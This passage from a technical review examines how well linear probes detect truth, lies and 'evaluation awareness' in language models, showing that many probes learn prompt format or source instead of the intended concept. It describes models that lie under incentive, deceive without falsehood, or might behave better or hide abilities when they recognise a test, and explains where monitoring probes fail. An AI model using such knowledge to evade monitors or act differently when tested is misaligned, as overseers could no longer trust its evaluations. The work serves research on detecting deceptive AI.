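Logistic regression did as well as TTPD on unseen topics but 15 points worse on the lies, so accuracy under one kind of change may poorly predict accuracy under another. Many of TTPD's remaining errors came from the threshold. TTPD misclassified about 200 false city statements and no true ones, although its AUROC on that dataset was 1.0.

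The results on lies need more caution. In one scenario, an estate agent who needs a sale is asked about pests in a house with hidden termites. In the matching scenario, the house has no termites. The model mostly lied when it had an incentive to and told the truth when it didn't, so a probe that detected the incentive would also have scored well. Only the six replies that were honest despite an incentive can distinguish a probe that detects lies from one that detects the incentive. TTPD classified 82% of these correctly, on average over repeated training runs. This is evidence against the simplest version of the incentive explanation, but six replies are too few to rule it out. The accuracies in the table also exclude half of the 208 replies because they were ambiguous or didn't fit the scenario.

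*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) covers a wider range of tasks. It describes about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for every combination of eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, each scored on all 18 datasets. The datasets included film reviews, news categories, science questions and the simple statements from Marks and Tegmark. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset. The probe that generalised best, trained to judge the category of encyclopedia entries, recovered 92.8% on average.

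Recovered accuracy is the transfer score divided by the ceiling, which makes transfer look better than it is because guessing already scores 50%. If the ceiling is 90%, a probe with 72% accuracy recovers 80% of it, but its improvement over guessing is only 55% of the ceiling's. Guessing alone recovers at least half of any ceiling, and 80% of a 62.5% ceiling. Most of the scores also come from comparing a true and a false answer to the same question, so they do not test whether one threshold separates true from false everywhere.

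The datasets came from three earlier papers, each with its own prompt style, and they fell into three clusters that matched those papers. Probes tended to transfer better within a cluster, which suggests that part of what they learned was tied to the format. The comparison does not test negation separately because it pooled the affirmative and negated versions of each dataset.

Probes for concepts other than truth can also do worse on unseen datasets than on random splits. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes for harmful prompts on 29 datasets and measured an AUROC of 0.998 with random splits. When they tested on a dataset left out of training, the AUROC was at best 0.918, averaged over the seven datasets that contained both harmful and harmless prompts.

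### Larger models, and deception without falsehood

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the original test, training probes on affirmative statements alone and scoring them on the negated versions. They argue that the failures came from the language models, not the probes. They tried four kinds of probe on eight Llama models and six topics. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the version of that model trained to follow instructions.

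Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, though, and such a score shows only that $g$ is longer than $p$, perhaps by very little. The trend with size is still credible, because it matches what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2. On a random split, the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 in a model with random weights, compared with 1.0 in the trained Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were therefore not creating the truth direction by themselves. Bao and colleagues also report that probes trained on simple statements transferred to question answering.

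For simple facts, the failure on negated statements has a good explanation and a workable remedy. It is less clear that $g$ represents truth rather than something closely related to it. Marks and Tegmark point out that their statements are all uncontroversial, so the true ones are also commonly believed. Separating truth from common belief requires statements for which the two differ. The 2024 comparison of 18 datasets tested this with questions whose popular answers are wrong. About 95% of its better probes appeared to detect more than likelihood, but many did worse than asking the model directly.

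Asking the model directly is a strong baseline for lie detection too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2025 that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even though some of the models had been trained to lie. The best technique the researchers found, asking a model trained to be more honest, raised this to 0.88. A truth probe is therefore useful as a lie detector only if it adds something to the model's own answer, and comparing the probe with chance doesn't show whether it does.

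Models can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could do this reliably. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag such statements. A deception probe would need training examples labelled as deceptive, and those labels depend on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to achieve, which are much harder to establish than the location of a city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question the assumptions behind truth probes more generally and propose a probe with more than two labels.

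## Test prompts and real requests in a confounded dataset

Developers test language models before release, assuming they will behave the same way with real users. But a model that can recognise a test might behave unusually well during it, or hide a dangerous ability. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness", and several groups have trained probes to detect it from a model's activations. Most of their datasets are confounded, because test prompts tend to look different from real requests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format, and found that the usual kind of probe misclassified almost every prompt where the two conflicted. Training on a crossed dataset removed nearly all of these errors, but the new probe may only have learned which source each prompt came from.

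### Evidence from Llama-3.3-70B

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built six training datasets of contrasting examples. For each dataset and each of the model's 80 layers, they subtracted the average activation for real use from the average for tests and used the difference as a probe. They came to rely on a dataset of questions asking whether the model knew it was being evaluated, with the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other.

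Nguyen and colleagues scored the probes on stages_oversight, part of a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. AUROC at the best layer for each training dataset ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The top probe had an advantage because its training data came from the same benchmark. The probe trained on yes-or-no questions scored 0.816. On the same prompts, a random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness instead of exploiting spurious correlations.

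These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of 80 layers using the same prompts. A bigger problem is that cues other than length and punctuation could also separate tests from requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that the tests in stages_oversight are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the other half of the dataset consists of real user requests. A classifier that used only the words in a prompt, not their order, reached an AUROC of 0.993 on unseen prompts. Words like "choice" and "choices" counted towards a test, and "write" and "me" towards a request. The classifier was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, so its score isn't directly comparable with that of a probe trained elsewhere. But its result does mean that any direction correlated with the multiple-choice format would score well.

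Nguyen and colleagues also tried their probes on other benchmarks and collections of user requests, and the yes-or-no probe transferred best. Holding out whole datasets doesn't remove the confound if the unseen tests are also formatted like tests. The probe's errors suggest that format mattered. It classified some real requests as tests, including one to find the three least common values in a list, which resembles a benchmark question.

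The interpretation matters because Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four datasets designed to reveal deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one dataset as tests, and 81% to 100% in the other three. The researchers suggested that models may already recognise such prompts as artificial. If the probe mostly responds to format, the percentages measure how much each dataset is formatted like a benchmark.

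### Crossing context with format

Devbunova varied two properties separately. The context is whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, and the format is whether it is laid out like a benchmark item or written as conversation. Each of the four combinations had its own source:

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, school science and arithmetic | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items |
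| Conversational format | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with a chatbot |

To fill the top right cell, Devbunova picked requests that suited a benchmark template and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them. For example, a request might become a multiple-choice question with four options while keeping its original task.

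Devbunova controlled for two simpler cues, prompt length and the presence of an answer. The benchmark items had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113, so Devbunova sampled messages to match the benchmark items' distribution of lengths, leaving 1,076 prompts in each group. Some of the rewritten requests also contained an answer, which benchmark prompts normally leave out. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards, so the answers had been hiding part of the effect of format.

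The standard probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its training data contained only benchmark items and ordinary ShareGPT messages, so context and format varied together. A second probe was trained on all four cells. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each layer-24 probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | True context | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
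|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark items | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | Test | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary requests | Real use | 0% | 0% |
| Requests rewritten as benchmark items | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by their format almost every time, and results at other layers were nearly the same. Formal language wasn't the cause, since the probe classified almost none of the requests as tests when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone without the benchmark layout.

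These answers may not all be mistakes. The labels record where a prompt came from, which the model cannot see. Four answer options are a good reason to suspect a test, but the opening line of an everyday dialogue is not. A probe that perfectly read the model's belief about whether a prompt is a test might therefore produce much the same pattern as the standard probe. The experiment shows that the standard probe doesn't track a prompt's origin, but it can't show whether the probe tracks what the model takes the prompt to be.

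### Why a probe learns the stronger cue

A layer with two activations shows how a probe can ignore information that the layer contains. Let $f$ be $+1$ for benchmark format and $-1$ for conversation, and let $c$ be $+1$ for a test and $-1$ for real use. Suppose the activations are

$$h = (3f + \varepsilon_1,\; c + \varepsilon_2),$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The layer represents both properties, but format three times as strongly.

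In the confounded dataset, $f$ always equals $c$. The average test prompt is at $(3, 1)$ and the average real request is at $(-3, -1)$. Since the noise is equal in every direction, the best probe has weights proportional to $(3, 1)$. With weights of $(3, 1)$, its output for a test prompt averages $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{10}$. Its accuracy on prompts like those in training is therefore $\Phi(10/\sqrt{10})$, or 99.9%.

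Suppose we now give this probe a test prompt written as conversation, so that $f = -1$ and $c = +1$. The output averages $-9 + 1 = -8$, so the probe is right with probability $\Phi(-8/\sqrt{10})$, which is 0.6%.

If the training data contain all four combinations equally often, format no longer helps predict context. The best weights are then $(0, 1)$, and the probe is right with probability $\Phi(1)$, about 84%, in either format. Only the training data have changed, not the activations.

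The failure of the standard probe therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of context. If the second activation were pure noise, a probe trained on the confounded data would have weights $(1, 0)$ and would misclassify 99.9% of conflicting prompts, compared with 99.4% when that activation represents context. Nobody knows the strengths of the two cues in a real model, so we can't use such a small difference to tell the two cases apart. Devbunova makes the same qualification and claims only that the usual training data fail to isolate evaluation awareness.

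Adding a few conflicting prompts may be enough to correct the probe, depending on how the researcher trains it. As with negated statements, a probe that uses the difference between the class averages needs a large share of them, and here it beats guessing on conflicting prompts only if they make up more than 44% of the training data. When the activations vary independently within each class, linear discriminant analysis also divides each weight by that activation's variance within a class. Conflicting prompts increase the variance of the format activation, so its weight shrinks faster as their share grows, and the probe beats guessing once that share exceeds 17%. Probes built from average differences, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, are therefore more vulnerable to an imperfectly balanced dataset.

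### When the concept alone would be enough

In the example above, the probe gains accuracy by using format. A probe can also use format when context alone is enough for a perfect score. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if the classes are perfectly separable and training continues long enough without a penalty on large weights.

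Four noiseless training prompts are enough to show the effect. As before, the first number is format and the second is context:

$$(1, 1), \quad (-1, 5) \quad \text{for tests}; \qquad (-1, -1), \quad (1, -5) \quad \text{for real use}.$$

The sign of the second number always gives the right label. The dataset is also crossed, with one prompt in each cell. A probe that uses only context has a boundary 1 unit from the nearest prompts. Weighting both activations equally increases this distance to $2/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, so the maximum-margin probe uses both. A new prompt at $(-1, 1)$, a test in conversational format, then falls exactly on the boundary.

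This happens because format agrees with context in the two prompts nearest the boundary. The other two are too far from the boundary to affect the solution. Kumar and colleagues need only this local correlation for their proof, so equal numbers of prompts in every cell don't guarantee that a probe ignores format.

They also propose a way to measure how much a classifier depends on the wrong cue. For a probe, it compares accuracy on the minority groups, where the usual correlation fails, with the accuracy of a clean probe on the same groups:

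$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe}}{\text{accuracy of the clean probe}}\right|.$$

The researcher trains the clean probe on examples that all share one value of the other property, such as prompts in a single format. In the two-activation example, the clean probe scores 84% on conflicting prompts and the confounded probe scores 0.6%, so $\psi$ is 0.99. If the confounded probe did as well as the clean one, $\psi$ would be 0.

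The theorem also casts doubt on removal tests, such as those that deleted part-of-speech information from BERT's activations. If the probe's direction includes features of the main task, deleting it harms performance on that task even when the network never used the concept. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this by training a classifier, using the language model RoBERTa, to detect contradictions between sentences without relying on negation words. They then applied the removal method to negation. When negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance, which a researcher could mistake for proof that it had relied on negation.

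### What the four-cell probe may have learned

Devbunova measured the four-cell probe's apparent success on a random split, so the held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Each source contained either only tests or only real requests. All the conversational tests came from MuTual, and all the real requests in benchmark format were rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.

A linear probe can pass such a test by identifying the source of each prompt, much as a letter probe could memorise 260 unrelated shapes. It only needs to learn to give MuTual and the original benchmarks the same label, and any consistent pattern in MuTual's spelling, spacing or choice of topics would help.

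Length may also help a probe tell tests from real requests, because the tests tend to be shorter in both formats. Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark items and the ordinary requests. MuTual's opening lines are shorter than either, and the rewritten requests are slightly longer than the original benchmark items.

The 100% score on conversational tests is suspicious because the opening line of a dialogue usually contains nothing to show that it belongs to a benchmark. A probe that identifies every such line as a test has probably found a feature of the source dataset.

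The closest thing to a test on new sources gave the opposite result. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse, and neither probe classified any of them as tests. This result isn't decisive, because many of the prompts could pass for requests from real users. But MuTual's everyday dialogue looks no more like a test, and 100% of it was classified as tests. Whether a source was in the training data explains the difference better than evaluation awareness does.

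Two checks could use the existing data. The first is a control task. The four cells can be divided into two pairs by context, by format, or in a third way that groups benchmark items with ordinary requests and conversational tests with rewritten requests. This third division corresponds to no simple concept. If a probe trained on it also scored close to 100% on a random split, the four-cell result would be very weak evidence for a representation of context.

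The other check is to hold out a format. A researcher could train a probe only on benchmark items and rewritten requests, then score it on MuTual lines and ordinary messages. DeepSeek-V3's writing style would predict the label in training but not in the test, and the training data would not include MuTual's peculiarities. The probe could still use topics typical of ShareGPT, the source of both groups of real requests, so a high score would need further checks. A low score would suggest that the four-cell probe had learned a separate rule for each format.

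### The same confound in conversation transcripts

Source identity also affects studies that ask a model directly whether it is looking at a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six language models generate transcripts from records of real use, then asked each model to judge the transcripts from all six. None of the transcripts came from an evaluation, so the choice of generating model should not have affected the scores, but it explained 11.25% of their variance. All six judges rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

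Li and colleagues replaced the last few messages of each conversation with new ones written by the judge. Even after they replaced nine messages, the original generator had about as much influence as before. They recommend using real conversations generated by the judge itself or a closely related model. They didn't train probes on activations, but a probe would face the same problem if most of its test transcripts came from one model and most of its real ones from another.

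### Testing new sources and new formats

A stronger test needs several sources in each cell, so that the researcher can leave out whole sources. Real requests in benchmark format probably don't need to come from a rewriting model. Nguyen and colleagues' misclassified requests are natural examples, and people also paste homework questions into chatbots. Conversational tests could come from safety evaluations written as ordinary chats. If some cells need rewriting, the same model should rewrite the prompts in every cell, so that its style doesn't reveal the label.

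The researcher would train the probe on some sources from each cell and score it on the others. Each unseen source counts as one observation, as each unseen font does for a letter probe. In a further round, the researcher would leave an entire format out of training, such as records of a model using software tools, and score the probe on that format. The researcher should also train and score a word-count classifier on the same splits, because a probe that can't beat it may be relying on vocabulary.

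The labels should also be checked by having people judge whether each prompt is a test or a real request, without knowing its source. If they do no better than chance on prompts from one source but the probe classifies nearly all of them correctly, the probe is probably detecting something specific to that source. The most informative prompts to keep would be those that people can identify as tests for reasons other than format.

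### Sixteen matched pairs

Another approach removes the confound from the training data by matching each test prompt with a nearly identical real one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) does this with 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. Both prompts in a pair have the same task, style, topic and length, but one presents the speaker as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator. The probe is the average difference between the paired prompts' activations at the last token.

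Heidari and colleagues tested this probe on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using it to distinguish prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real conversations in the WildChat collection. AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed close to 0.5. The researchers argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on surface features because the training pairs were matched.

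Matching prevents the probe from learning that tests are multiple-choice questions. But MASK and WildChat still differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, and a direction learned from matched pairs can correlate with those differences. For example, the model may associate an AI evaluator with formal, carefully specified tasks, and MASK prompts may also be formal and carefully specified. The random directions don't separate the two datasets, but the learned direction could still do so by representing formality.

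The pairs also state the context outright, so the probe may have learned how the model represents being told that it is talking to an evaluator. The model may represent this differently when it works it out from other clues. If the probe could also distinguish benchmark prompts that don't mention an evaluator from matched real requests, that would be good evidence of a shared representation.

Some of the results fit poorly with a single direction for evaluation awareness. In the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers. In Nemotron, the last-token score was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance after that. Averaging over all tokens instead gave a score of about 0.3 in the middle layers. A threshold set on two other benchmarks produced below-chance accuracy on MASK. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the information is present but its sign depends on the benchmark,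 much as the sign of a truth direction can depend on negation.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

A probe built from matched pairs also depends on how the pairs are worded. Noël wrote six introductions announcing an evaluation and six describing real use, combined them into 36 pairings, and followed every introduction with the same tasks. In ten open models, directions computed from the same pairing on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairings had an average cosine of 0.37.

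The wording therefore corresponds to the font, and 0.37 is a low abstraction score. As with fonts, averaging over pairings would help only to a limited extent. If the directions from any two pairings had a cosine of 0.37, the average direction's cosine with the direction from a new pairing would not exceed 0.61, however many pairings were averaged.

This sensitivity can change a study's conclusion. Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that probe scores for evaluation awareness rise with model size, while Archit Manek found in 2026 that they fall. Noël reproduced both results with four Qwen2.5 models. When Noël kept the same announcement of an evaluation and changed only the description of real use, the correlation between score and model size went from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were fairly consistent between separate halves of the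 test prompts, so the wording had a real effect.

Noël also measured how well a meaningless direction could score. The probes in Manek's study came from 204 pairs of answers, and Noël randomly swapped which answer in each pair counted as the positive example. Noël then ran the same search for the best layer on the resulting directions, which had no consistent meaning. The published scores measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5, whether above or below. Across four models and two prompt formats, the meaningless directions' average scores were 70–116% of the published ones.

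Nguyen and colleagues drew their random direction for one fixed layer but chose the probe's layer from 80, which made the random baseline easier to beat. A fairer control would give the random directions the same choice of layers and report how widely their scores vary. The average score is not very informative, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4, so high and low scores tend to cancel out.

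Noël estimates that comparing models requires about nine pairings where current studies use one, assuming that models differ as much as the published scores suggest. More test prompts would hardly help, because different wordings rank the models in different orders. These findings concern the reliability of the probes, and Noël leaves open whether the models represent being evaluated. Scoring directions from many wordings on new sources in all four of Devbunova's cells would address that question more directly.
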